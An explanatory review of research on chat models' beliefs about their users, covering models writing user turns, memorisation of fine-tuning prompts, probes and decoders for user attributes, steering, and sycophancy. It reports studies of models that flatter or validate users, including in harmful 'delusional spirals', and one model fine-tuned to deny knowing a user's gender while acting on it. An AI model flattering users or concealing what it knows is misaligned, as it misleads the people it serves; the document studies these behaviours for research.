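In one genuine follow-up, GLM-4.7 wrote a user message complaining that the shorter of two cover letters it had just written for a job at Google was still too long, and asking for a shorter version. In a typical failure, Qwen3.5-27B correctly worked out how many arm-wrestling matches a man had lost, then copied the whole problem as the user's next message.

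The three families failed in different ways. The Qwen3.5 models repeated the user's question in 78.5 per cent of cases. The gpt-oss models restated or continued the assistant's answer in 70.2 per cent. GLM-4.7 most often wrote a plan for the task, in 43.0 per cent.

The gpt-oss models also respond differently to sampling. Even at temperature 1, gpt-oss-120b follows up on only 0.1 per cent of GSM8K problems, while gpt-oss-20b reaches 47 per cent on the harder science questions. Some of these follow-ups are not things a user would write. One from gpt-oss-120b, which the judge accepted as genuine, is leaked private reasoning about whether a molecule is chiral. The greedy results for these models are also uncertain, because one table in the paper gives gpt-oss-20b a rate of 20.7 per cent on the harder science questions and another gives 1.0 per cent.

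### Why a low rate may not mean ignorance

Greedy decoding can hide what a model has learned. Suppose 20 per cent of users repeated their question word for word, while the rest wrote follow-ups with many different openings, each used by at most 5 per cent of users. A model that predicted this perfectly would repeat the question every time under greedy decoding, because that is the most common opening. At temperature 1, it would write a follow-up 80 per cent of the time. The rates at temperature 1 are therefore closer to the model's prediction of how often users follow up.

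We also don't know what the right forecast would be, because the benchmarks include no follow-ups written by people. Someone who has just received the correct answer to a mathematics problem may well leave or ask about the next problem, and both count as failures here. Some of the Qwen3.5 models' failures were single tokens or empty messages, and an empty message might be the best prediction for a user who has nothing more to say.

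A good follow-up may not depend much on the assistant's answer either. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examines 50 follow-up messages, chosen because models had handled them better without seeing their own earlier replies. Many were specific enough to answer from scratch. This sample doesn't represent follow-ups in general, but it shows that a real follow-up can look a lot like a new request.

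Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether models would follow up more often if the reply gave the user more to respond to. In one test, they cut off the last quarter of the assistant's answer. On GSM8K, this raised the follow-up rate under greedy decoding from 1.0 to 55.0 per cent for GLM-4.7 and from 0 to 24.2 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, while Qwen3.5-27B stayed at zero. In one case, GLM-4.7 wrote a user turn telling the assistant to complete its answer.

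In a second test, the researchers added a general question such as "What do you think?" to the end of the answer. This raised gpt-oss-120b's rate on IFBench from 1.3 to 25.7 per cent. GLM-4.7 changed 99 per cent of its messages, but its rate rose only from 4.7 to 5.0 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B changed 6.3 per cent of its messages, so the end of the assistant's answer seems to have little effect on what it writes as the user.

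Using real conversations also makes a large difference. Shekkizhar and colleagues chose conversations in which the user had written another message, removed that message and had the models write one instead. Qwen3.5-2B produced genuine follow-ups in 36.7 per cent of conversations about health and 19.4 per cent of those in a second collection, compared with 2 per cent or less on the benchmarks. A follow-up was a much better guess in these conversations because the user had continued in all of them. But the rates depend heavily on the judge. A smaller judge model accepted 21.2 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's messages in the health conversations, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted 4.8 per cent.

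### Training on the assistant's side changes the user's side

Shekkizhar and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-2B with the CollabLLM method, which favors replies that help the rest of the conversation go well. They made about 5,000 multi-turn examples from 200 hard mathematics problems. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning. Neither version was trained to predict user turns.

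| Version of Qwen3.5-2B | GSM8K problems solved (%) | Follow-ups on IFBench (%) | Follow-ups on harder science questions (%) | Follow-ups in health conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 62.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 36.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.3 | 48.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 46.5 |

Training only on the assistant's words therefore changed what the model wrote as the user. The model might have learned how users respond from their messages in the training conversations. But on the benchmarks it was also following up on its own answers, which the training may have changed. If a collaborative assistant ends its answer with a question, the user's next message is much easier to write. In the health conversations, where the assistant's side was fixed, the gain from supervised fine-tuning was 18 points, compared with 44 to 47 on the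 benchmarks. So the changed answers probably account for some of the effect, but not all of it.

### Opening messages from an empty conversation

A chat model can write a user's first message more easily than a follow-up. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 chat models only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models continued with a plausible request, such as a question about what material to use for building a nest. The researchers then fed each request back to the model in the normal way to get an answer. They repeated this to produce 4 million pairs of requests and answers without starting from any example questions.

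When the researchers extended the method to longer conversations, the models sometimes stopped writing as the user, especially the 8-billion-parameter one, so the researchers added a system message telling them to play that role. This fits the Qwen3.5 failures. These models may have learned to write an opening request after a user marker, even partway through a conversation.

The requests are good training data. A Llama 3 base model fine-tuned on them matched the official chat version on some tests. But they may not resemble what people ask. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) sampled a million texts from the open model OLMo 2 in a similar way and compared them with its fine-tuning data. Many were very close to a training example, sometimes differing only in details such as the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. The text a model writes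 after the user marker may therefore reflect the prompts in a fine-tuning dataset more than the habits of users.

### How a model could learn requests it never had to predict

Xu and colleagues report that their method works even on models trained with the user's turns masked. They suggest that such models keep an implicit memory of the instructions in their training data, but leave this for others to test. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) suggests instead that masking may leave chat models unable to generate user prompts.

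Masking greatly reduces how much of the exact wording a model memorizes. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a model prepared in advance to recite the questions it would later be fine-tuned on. On a scale where 100 per cent is a verbatim match, its recitations averaged 29.8 per cent after fine-tuning on every token and 5.2 per cent when the questions were masked.

Masking doesn't seem to remove all trace of the questions, though. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, asked two models for questions on about 400 topics in mathematics and coding, and counted how many of the models' training questions came back almost word for word. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, the rate was between 0 and 0.5 per cent before fine-tuning, between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent after masked fine-tuning, and between 1.2 and 2.3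 per cent after unmasked fine-tuning. The rate might have risen after masked fine-tuning because answers often repeat parts of the question. The models may also have become more likely to write the kind of problem they had practised solving.

An OpenAI experiment helps explain why models retain so little of masked words. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite emails that ended with a four-digit code. The code was always in the reply that the model had to predict. When the masked input also contained the code, the model could copy it and barely memorized it, even after many repetitions. When the input left the code out, the model had to learn it and could come to recall it reliably. Fine-tuning thus does little to make a model memorize a user's words when it can read them from the conversation.

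If so, most of the ability to write opening requests probably comes from earlier training without a mask. Barbero and colleagues found that fine-tuning examples were much more likely to resurface if similar text had also appeared in pretraining or mid-training. That finding is consistent with this explanation, though it is only a correlation.

Barbero and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on a Qwen 2.5 base model made many of the training questions more probable, in some cases raising the probability from about one in a hundred billion to one in a hundred thousand. The model could even recite some questions verbatim, although it had been rewarded only for its answers. The previous explanation doesn't cover this result, and they don't know why it happened. Perhaps the model often restated the problem in its reasoning, so that rewarding a correct answer also reinforced the words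 of the question.

### From the user's lines to the user model

Most of the models tested have near-zero follow-up rates under greedy decoding, but they follow up much more often when they sample or when the assistant's answer is visibly incomplete. Qwen3.5 in particular seems able to follow up, though a follow-up is rarely its most probable continuation. It is less clear what this ability consists of. GLM-4.7's complaint about the cover letter shows that the model can compare an answer with a request, but not that it has inferred anything about the person who made the request.

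A low rate is even weaker evidence about the inferences behind a model's replies, because understanding a user and writing like one are different skills. But a belief that shapes the assistant's replies can also show up when the model writes as the user. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned a model to give advice suited to users of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. When they started a user's message and let the model complete it, a second model could guess the gender from the result more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. However, the training had given the model the same belief about every user, so it never had to infer anything from a conversation. Starting the assistant's reply instead worked about as well. *AuditBench* (2026) also has models write as the user to look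 for hidden behaviors, assuming that chat models are fairly good at playing users without having been trained to.

A better test of the user model would keep the assistant's last answer the same and vary the user. Researchers could take conversations in which the earlier messages came from either novices or experts, add an identical answer containing a mistake, and sample a hundred user turns from the model for each. If the model's messages corrected the mistake more often for experts than for novices, and the difference was about as large as it is among real users, the model would have inferred something about who was asking and used it to predict their reply. The genuine follow-up rate doesn't measure this, because a model could follow up every time and still write the same message for everyone.

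## Reading a model's beliefs about its user

Having a model write the user's next message is an indirect way to find out what it has inferred about the user. Researchers can also ask the model directly, examine the assumptions in its replies, or read its activations. These methods often produce different results, so we first need to define what counts as a belief about the user.

Suppose that a housing lawyer, curious about chatbots, types "My landlord kept my deposit. Is that legal?" How much does the model think this person knows about housing law? Four things could serve as an answer, and they could all differ:

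| | Where it comes from | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | What the user actually knows | Expert |
| Stated belief | The model's answer when asked | "I can't tell" |
| Revealed belief | What the model's replies assume | Novice (they explain what a deposit is) |
| Decoded belief | A classifier's reading of the activations | Some knowledge |

The stated belief can differ from the revealed one because chat models often avoid commenting on a person's characteristics. In an extreme case, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model to deny knowing its user's gender while giving gendered advice. The decoded belief can differ from both because a probe trained on messages from real lawyers and real novices learns to use anything in the activations that separates the two groups, including traces of wording that don't affect the replies.

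Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research group Transluce, take the replies as the standard. To find a revealed belief, they continue the conversation with a question whose best answer depends on the attribute, and sample n replies. A second language model then judges which value each reply assumes, with "none of the above" as an option. The revealed belief is the average of the judge's probabilities:

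p(a) = (1/n) · Σᵢ P(judge picks value a | reply i)

If the judge gives "novice" a probability of 0.9 for one reply to the lawyer and 0.5 for another, then p(novice) is the average, 0.7. A model may treat everyone as a novice, so Choi and colleagues get a baseline by asking the same question without any information about the user. If the baseline is 0.75, the conversation did not make the model more likely to treat the lawyer as a novice.

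The follow-up question can also produce the belief it is supposed to measure. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. A belief here is a pattern in the model's behavior, which doesn't imply that the model is aware of anything or that it had an answer before the question.

A method for reading beliefs from activations has to pass two tests. The consistency test checks whether the decoded belief matches the revealed one. In the control test, researchers steer the model by changing its activations until the decoded belief switches, say from novice to expert, and check whether its replies switch too.

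### Probes and a dashboard

Most work on this question starts from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, in which Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for representations of four user attributes in Llama-2-Chat-13B: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They lacked a large collection of real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate 13,900. They typically prompted the model to write a conversation between an assistant and, for example, a male user, and to make sure it reflected the user's gender. When GPT-4 classified the conversations, its answers matched the intended label 88 per cent of the time for age, 93 per cent for gender and 95 per cent for socioeconomic status.

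Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on these conversations. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence in the assistant's voice, "I think the age of this user is", and read the activations at its last token. For the control probes, they read the activations at the end of the user's last message. The reading probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on held-out conversations, and the control probes were right 91 to 96 per cent of the time.

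They then steered the model by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to its activations while it answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they steered one reply towards each of two contrasting values, such as female and male, and GPT-4 had to identify which reply was which. Guessing would get about 15 of the 30 right. GPT-4 got 28 to 30 right with the control probes and 24 to 28 with the reading probes, so the reading probes were worse for steering even though they were slightly more accurate at reading.

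Steering can change the content of the model's answers as well as their style. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model initially offered both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights. However, the steering may have been stronger than anything an ordinary conversation produces.

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that showed the probes' readings beside the chat and let users correct them. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard was right 78 per cent of the time, averaged across age, gender and education. Eight participants were surprised that the model represented their traits at all, or that it did so this accurately.

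The accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the participants were alike. All 19 had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. The probes also put everyone aged 18 to 64 in a single category. If neither of the two oldest participants was over 64, a dashboard that showed "adult, college, female" to everybody would have been right about 86 per cent of the time.

The dashboard's mistakes are better evidence that it was showing the model's beliefs. One participant, a man who had not mentioned his gender, kept getting suggestions for women's clothes, including dresses, while the dashboard showed that the model took him for a woman. Several times, Chen and colleagues saw a probe reading that was wrong about the user but matched how the model was treating them. These are anecdotes, but they are what one would expect if the probes were detecting the model's beliefs about users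 rather than users' actual traits.

### What the words alone give away

The probes may owe their high scores to cues in the wording, such as frequent mentions of grandchildren by the invented "older adult" users.

Garg tests for this with three quantities. The floor is the accuracy that a simple classifier can reach from restricted information, such as the wording of the text, without using the language model. The ceiling is the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the full input. The headroom is the gap between them, and a probe's result is informative only to the extent that it uses this headroom:

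share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Probes for geography did well in Garg's check. Researchers had trained them to predict the coordinates of places around the world from Llama-2-70B's activations at the places' names, and they explained 91 per cent of the variation. The spelling of the names alone explains 61 per cent, so the probes recover (91 − 61) / (100 − 61), or 77 per cent, of the variation that spelling leaves unexplained. The model evidently has information about where places are that their spelling doesn't supply.

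Garg trained classifiers to predict the four user attributes from counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the conversations Chen and colleagues released. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Chance" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, and the last column is for a text classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's.

| Attribute | Chance | Reading probe | Control probe | Text only | Text only, other model's conversations |
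|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 88 |
| Gender | 50 | 94 | 91 | 92 | 76 |
| Education | 33 | 96 | 93 | 97 | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 97 | 95 | 96 | 90 |

The reading probes do about as well as word counts, and the control probes do slightly worse. For gender, the share of headroom is about a quarter, but this figure means very little because the headroom is only eight points. The floor's margin of error runs from 89 to 94 per cent, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly a half. The probes' accuracy generally rose from the earlier layers to the later ones, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that the probes were picking up more than the text. But later layers might just make the telltale words easier for a linear probe to find.

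Garg interprets the lower scores in the last column as a sign that the classifiers rely partly on the writing style of the model that invented the conversation. This fits the results for age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored five to seven points higher than one trained on GPT-3.5's. It fits gender less well, because a classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached only 77 per cent. Those conversations seem to reveal gender less clearly, whichever model's text the classifier was trained on.

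Given this result, the probe accuracies are no longer evidence that Llama-2-Chat has a user model, but as Garg points out, the result isn't evidence that the model lacks one. Someone who reads about a writer's grandchildren and concludes that the writer is old has formed a belief, even though a program that counts words could get the same answer. In conversations written to display an attribute, accuracy can't distinguish forming a belief from counting words. The steering results also stand, because a floor limits what a correlation can show but doesn't affect what happens when researchers change the activations.

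A better test would make wording less useful to the probe. In another study that Garg rechecked, researchers trained probes to recognize true statements about which of two numbers was larger, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. Word counts did no better than chance, while the probes were right 97 per cent of the time. The obvious equivalent for user attributes is to train a probe on one model's conversations and test it on another's, where the floor of 76 to 90 per cent leaves some room for a probe to do better. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on both models' conversations together, so their published accuracies can't be compared with these lower floors.

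### After a change of subject

Kamdar's blog post *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) reports an experiment that included a text-only comparison from the start. The attribute was whether the user believed, disbelieved or was unsure about a claim such as "honey goes bad", rather than a demographic trait. GPT-5-mini played users who conveyed their view in their first message without stating it outright, chatted about something unrelated for three to six turns, and then returned to the topic with a neutral question. Kamdar trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B's activations and tested them on claims that were not in their training data.

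At the end of the first message, the probe identified the user's view 93.1 per cent of the time and a classifier on the text 86.4 per cent. At the end of the last message, after the detour, the figures were 81.7 and 57.9 per cent. The probe's lead at that point depends on which classifier it is compared with. Most of the text after a detour is irrelevant, which makes the classifier's task harder, and the classifier given only the first message beat the probe's later score by nearly five points. The experiment therefore shows that information about the user's view was still available many messages later, when the question that might call for it arrived, but not that the model worked out more than can be inferred from the wording.

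Kamdar also tested how information about the user's view reaches the last token. Attention lets a language model use information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. When Kamdar blocked attention from the last token to the user's first message and retrained the probes, their accuracy fell to between 38 and 40 per cent, where chance is about 33. A separate probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80 per cent. Qwen3-8B seems to retrieve the user's view from the first message when needed rather than carry it forward through later tokens, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

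Attempts to steer the model with these probes failed. The directions that separated believers from disbelievers differed widely between claims, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 (1 would mean identical). A model of this size may have no general "the user believes this" direction, or the method may have missed it.

### A decoder trained on revealed beliefs

Choi and colleagues trained the reading method on conversations in which the model's replies showed that it had adopted a belief about the user. Chen and colleagues had earlier labelled each conversation with the attribute the user was supposed to have.

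Their training data, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes, from marital status to how often the user exercises. Each example has a system message that conveys a value, such as exercising a few times a month, and a user message whose answer should depend on it, such as "How many calories should I be eating per day?" They kept an example only if the model's replies revealed the intended value more strongly with the system message than without it, which left about 20 per cent of the examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 26 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. So most of the time, these models' replies didn't visibly reflect a fact about the user even when the system message supplied it, although some of the discarded examples were poor ones.

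Instead of a probe, they trained a decoder, a copy of the chat model with a small set of additional trained parameters. The decoder takes the chat model's activations as input, followed by a question such as "What does the model believe is the user's gender?", and answers in words. One decoder can therefore handle many attributes, including some it never saw in training. It received activations only from the user's message, so it couldn't read the answer directly from the system message. The message about calories is the same whoever sends it, so a classifier given only those words would have little evidence about the user. SynthSys thus avoids Garg's objection in one respect, but it mostly tests whether a model carries forward what it was told, not whether it can infer something from how a person writes.

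For a harder test, they used PRISM, the collection of real conversations that Naous and colleagues also used. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to continue each conversation with a Wikipedia-style information box about the user, and separately with the user's obituary. They kept only the conversations for which both texts gave the same gender, even if it was wrong. On these, the decoder matched the user's true gender 61 per cent of the time and the model's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time. When asked directly, the model gave the true gender 56 per cent of the time.

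A good method for reading a model's beliefs should show this pattern, because it should reproduce the model's mistakes. The decoder also predicted revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on the true genders of PRISM users, even though the probe had the advantage of training on the same kind of conversation. Training probes on true labels is common, but it seems to be a poor way to find out what a model assumes when the clues are subtle.

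However, the evidence from real conversations covers only one attribute in one small model, and only conversations in which the model's two answers agreed. Choi and colleagues couldn't find follow-up questions that worked for the other attributes, or for the 70-billion-parameter model, without heavily biasing the answer. They also didn't compare the decoder with a classifier on the text, which might predict the model's guesses about gender fairly well too.

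For the larger model, Choi and colleagues could therefore only compare answers with the users' true genders. The decoder was right 47 per cent of the time. Asking the model directly gave the right answer 26 per cent of the time with an open question and 6 per cent with multiple choice, much worse than for the smaller model. Picking "male" or "female" at random would be right about half the time, so the larger model presumably usually declined to guess or chose another option. They suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. With only two models tested, it is just as possible that developers had trained this one to be more careful about gender. The decoder did no better than guessing at random, so its lead mostly reflects how poorly asking worked.

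### Reading without steering

Choi and colleagues tested whether they could use the decoder to change the model's beliefs about a user. If the model believed a user was from Switzerland, for example, they adjusted its activations in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the decoder more likely to answer "Lebanon". They then put the altered activations back into the chat model and checked which country it assumed.

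One decoder read a single middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, and another read every layer. Neither was clearly better at reading the model's beliefs about its user. The decoder that read every layer steered the model well for most pairs of values across gender, country, occupation and religion, while the single-layer decoder steered it poorly in all four categories. The single-layer decoder's own answer switched from Switzerland to Lebanon, but the chat model's replies did not change to the same degree.

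In other comparisons too, decoders that were good at reading weren't always good at steering. A decoder trained on more general questions about a model's activations was almost perfect at reading users' self-descriptions but much worse at steering. Skipping the filter on revealed beliefs made decoders somewhat worse at reading but barely changed their steering.

A further experiment helps explain why the single-layer decoder failed. Choi and colleagues found small groups of neurons (single units of the network, each with one activation per token) that influenced which country the chat model assumed: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they increased the activations of the France neurons, the model became more likely to write "France" in the user's information box, and both decoders' answers changed accordingly, although neither had encountered such changes in training.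 So the single-layer decoder does respond to changes that affect the model's output. It seems to fail because it also responds to changes that don't, and a search for whatever alters its answer will find those first.

### Neurons and concepts

They found these neurons with a method that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The method estimates how much each neuron contributed to a particular output by multiplying the neuron's activation by the output's sensitivity to that activation. It calculates the sensitivities using a simplified version of the network.

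Arora and colleagues applied the method to gender in Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, a user describes lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for an information box. The researchers write the start of the model's reply, up to the word "gender", and the model continues with "Male". They then looked for neurons whose contributions separated one gender from the others. One neuron in a late layer contributed more in every "male" case than in any other case, averaging 5.2 per cent of the output compared with 1.0 per cent in the other cases. Its automatically generated description mentions gender markers. The best neuron for "female" separated the cases less cleanly, contributing 5.0 per cent compared with 2.3 per cent.

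A neuron can separate users cleanly by gender without being a gender neuron. The list for non-binary users includes seven neurons that Arora and colleagues had excluded from their main experiments because they are active on every kind of task. Several of these separate non-binary users from the rest almost perfectly, because they contribute less when the user is non-binary. Perhaps their share shrinks only because other neurons contribute more in those cases. Arora and colleagues report steering the country neurons but not the gender neurons. They also call the gender task relatively contrived, since they wrote the start of the model's reply in a way that forces it to name a gender.

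They also observe that the model's inferences about the user are not stored at a fixed position in the text, which makes them hard to find. This fits Kamdar's result. If a model works out or looks up what it needs when a question calls for it, there may be no belief about the user's gender to find while the conversation is about train times.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make the decoder's answers easier to check. Their system first reduces the activations at each token to 16 concepts from a learned list of 32,768, and the decoder must answer from those concepts alone. The first part doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its selection to the answer. The researchers trained the system on web text and then on SynthSys, leaving out gender and age. When trained on at least 36 million tokens of web text, it identified these two attributes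 about as well as a decoder with access to the full activations.

The advantage is that a person can look at the concepts behind an answer, but these aren't always reassuring. In one example, the system message said the user was a woman, and the active concepts included one for words such as "her", "girl" and "she". In another, the user was a man, and the relevant concepts were the names Jeff and Luis. Huang and colleagues did not test whether changing these concepts would change how the model treats the user.

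*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* covers more models, reading and steering 13 attributes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. It compresses the activations into a "user vector". Probes can read the attributes from this vector almost as well as from the original activations. The steering experiments include pushes in random directions for comparison, which is useful because a large enough push in any direction might change a reply.

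### Which beliefs models hold and which they act on

The evidence varies a great deal from one attribute and model to another:

| Attribute | Model | Can researchers read it? | Does changing it change the replies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education, socioeconomic status | Llama-2-Chat-13B | Yes, but no better than from the text | Yes |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes, with 73% agreement in real conversations | Yes, in synthetic self-descriptions |
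| Country, occupation, religion | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes, in synthetic self-descriptions | Yes, for most pairs of values |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-70B | Yes in synthetic data, poorly in real conversations | Not tested |
| View of a factual claim | Qwen3-8B | Yes, even after a change of subject | No reliable effect |

The evidence is strongest for gender in Llama-3.1-8B. A decoder's readings agree with the model's behavior in real conversations, and steering and neuron-level results from synthetic conversations support the same conclusion. The case for Llama-2-Chat-13B now depends almost entirely on steering results. Both models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose activations outside researchers can't inspect.

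Steering a model towards "low socioeconomic status" shows that its replies can depend on that internal direction, but not that they do when a real user mentions being short of money. Removing a signal that is already present is a better test of whether the model ordinarily uses it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap". It identifies an internal signal whose strength tracks how far such cues shift a model's recommendations, and uses the signal's average direction to suppress the shift.

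None of these experiments compared models trained with and without loss on the user's turns, so they can't show where the inferences came from. Most of the attributes are also demographic, chosen because they are easy to label. Whether a model will flatter a tenant, for example, depends less on the tenant's age or country than on whether the tenant wants to hear that the landlord is in the wrong, and detecting that takes different probes.

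## Sycophancy and what the model assumes the user wants

A tenant who asks "Was I wrong to refuse to pay for the floor?" may want a judgment or may just want to hear that the landlord is being unreasonable. People face the same ambiguity with one another. *Verbalizing LLMs' Assumptions to Reduce Sycophancy*, a workshop abstract, gives the example of "does my outfit look OK?", which may be a request for reassurance. Chat models might be sycophantic because they too often assume that a user who wants a judgment wants reassurance.

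### Agreeing with claims and siding with people

Factual sycophancy is agreement with a false claim. In one test question, the user asks which First Lady had a spaniel called Millie and says they think it was Laura Bush but aren't sure. Millie belonged to Barbara Bush, so a model that confirms the guess is factually sycophantic.

Social sycophancy concerns the user's conduct, feelings or framing of a situation, where there is often no fact to check. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. In one post, a driver admits to parking in spaces reserved for pregnant women, justifies it by calling the spaces a publicity stunt, and asks whether parking there is really a big deal. A model that only sympathized with the driver's irritation would be socially sycophantic.

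A reply can be socially sycophantic by disagreeing with the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model that answers "You did what's right for you." The model contradicts the user's claim to take the user's side.

Tests of different kinds of sycophancy can rank models in opposite orders. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether a model abandons its answers when the user objects, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests social sycophancy. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with checkable claims, and only 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or character. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3 per cent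 called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed about whether a warm tone or softened criticism counts.

### Asking models what the user wants

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tested the reassurance hypothesis in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* by asking models about their users. In the open version of the method, the model lists its three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each, before replying. For the driver, GPT-4o assigned 0.5 to frustration at being excluded, 0.3 to looking for justification and 0.2 to rebellion against social norms.

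They collected such descriptions for 500 messages from each of six datasets. Three of the datasets consist of personal questions: requests for advice, messages about conflicts, and r/AmITheAsshole posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. In the descriptions of these users, "seeking validation" was the most common pair of words. For the r/AmITheAsshole posts, it appeared in 28 per cent of GPT-4o's outputs and 27 per cent of Gemini's. For trivia questions, a common phrase was "seeking confirmation". For the ordinary conversations in WildChat, the word "validation" appeared in only 2 per cent of the assumptions.

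These guesses are only slightly better than the models' lower-ranked ones. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues had models list ten possible descriptions of a user and asked people to choose the best of the first, fifth and tenth. People chose the first somewhat more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The difference was significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

In the structured version, the model scores the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. Five come from a psychological classification of the support people seek, and Cheng, Sieh and colleagues added four that they thought might affect sycophancy. The table gives their predictions and the average scores for three kinds of message:

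| Assumption about the user | Predicted effect on sycophancy | r/AmITheAsshole posts | Trivia question with a wrong guess | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants emotional support | Raises | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Wants company | Raises | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Wants to belong to a group | Raises | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Wants validation | Raises | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Is right | Raises | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
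| Knows more than the model | Raises | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Wants information or guidance | Lowers | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Wants practical help | Lowers | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Wants objectivity | Lowers | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The models rate people with personal disputes as wanting validation much more than other users do. But they rate the same people as wanting information or guidance slightly more than validation. Since the models rate these users as wanting both, something else must explain why the models' replies favor validation.

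These are all beliefs the model stated, and they may not match the assumptions behind its replies. Asking for them can also change the replies, which in some cases became more sycophantic after the model wrote out its scores. Still, replies were more emotionally validating when the model had scored the user high on wanting emotional support (a correlation of 0.62), and they accepted the user's framing more when it had scored the user as right (0.47).

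Cheng, Sieh and colleagues also had three models score eight real transcripts, each over 500 turns long. The transcripts came from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm in "delusional spirals" with chatbots. With all three models, the assumptions that the researchers expected to raise sycophancy scored higher than the others. As the conversations went on, these scores rose for GPT-4o and Gemini. For Llama-70B, both groups of scores fell, possibly because it performs worse on long texts.

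A rising score may be accurate. Someone sinking into a delusion may want more and more emotional support from a chatbot, and a model could recognize this correctly and still respond badly. In 180 simulated conversations of a similar kind, the scores for emotional support, belonging and company rose with all three models. The score for wanting validation fell with two of them and showed no trend with the third, so the assumption most closely tied to flattery does not explain the pattern.

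### Steering the assumptions

To find out whether such assumptions affect replies, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues trained linear probes on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each probe predicts one of the nine scores from the model's activations, averaged over the user's message:

ŷ = v · h̄ + b

Here h̄ is the average activation, v is the direction the probe has learned and b is a constant. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations h while the model wrote its reply:

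h_steered = h + α · v

Adding α · v to every activation changes the probe's reading by α times the squared length of v, so a positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative α weakens it. In the experiment, α ranged from −4 to 4, and a language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three types of social sycophancy. Validation means affirming the user's feelings, indirectness means offering mild suggestions instead of clear guidance, and framing means accepting the user's premise.

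Each assumption had seven probes, because several models supplied the scores for the probes to learn. The table counts the probes that had a statistically significant effect as the assumption grew stronger:

| Assumption strengthened | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants emotional support | Rises (7 of 7) | Rises (7 of 7) | No clear effect |
| Wants validation | Rises (at least 6 of 7) | Mixed | Little effect |
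| Is right | Rises (2 of 7) | Little effect | Rises (3 of 7) |
| Wants information or guidance | Falls (7 of 7) | Mixed | Falls (6 of 7) |
| Wants objectivity | No clear effect | Rises (6 of 7) | No clear effect |

These counts come from rank correlations, which show how steadily sycophancy changed with each step of steering but not by how much. The changes in framing, for example, were steady but small.

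The hypothesis is best supported for validation. A model's replies become more comforting when its activations move towards "this user wants emotional support" and less comforting when they move towards "this user wants information". However, strengthening the assumption that the user wants validation did not reliably make the model vaguer or more willing to accept a doubtful premise. For a tenant who has misunderstood the lease, it is much more important that the model challenges the premise than that it sounds less sympathetic.

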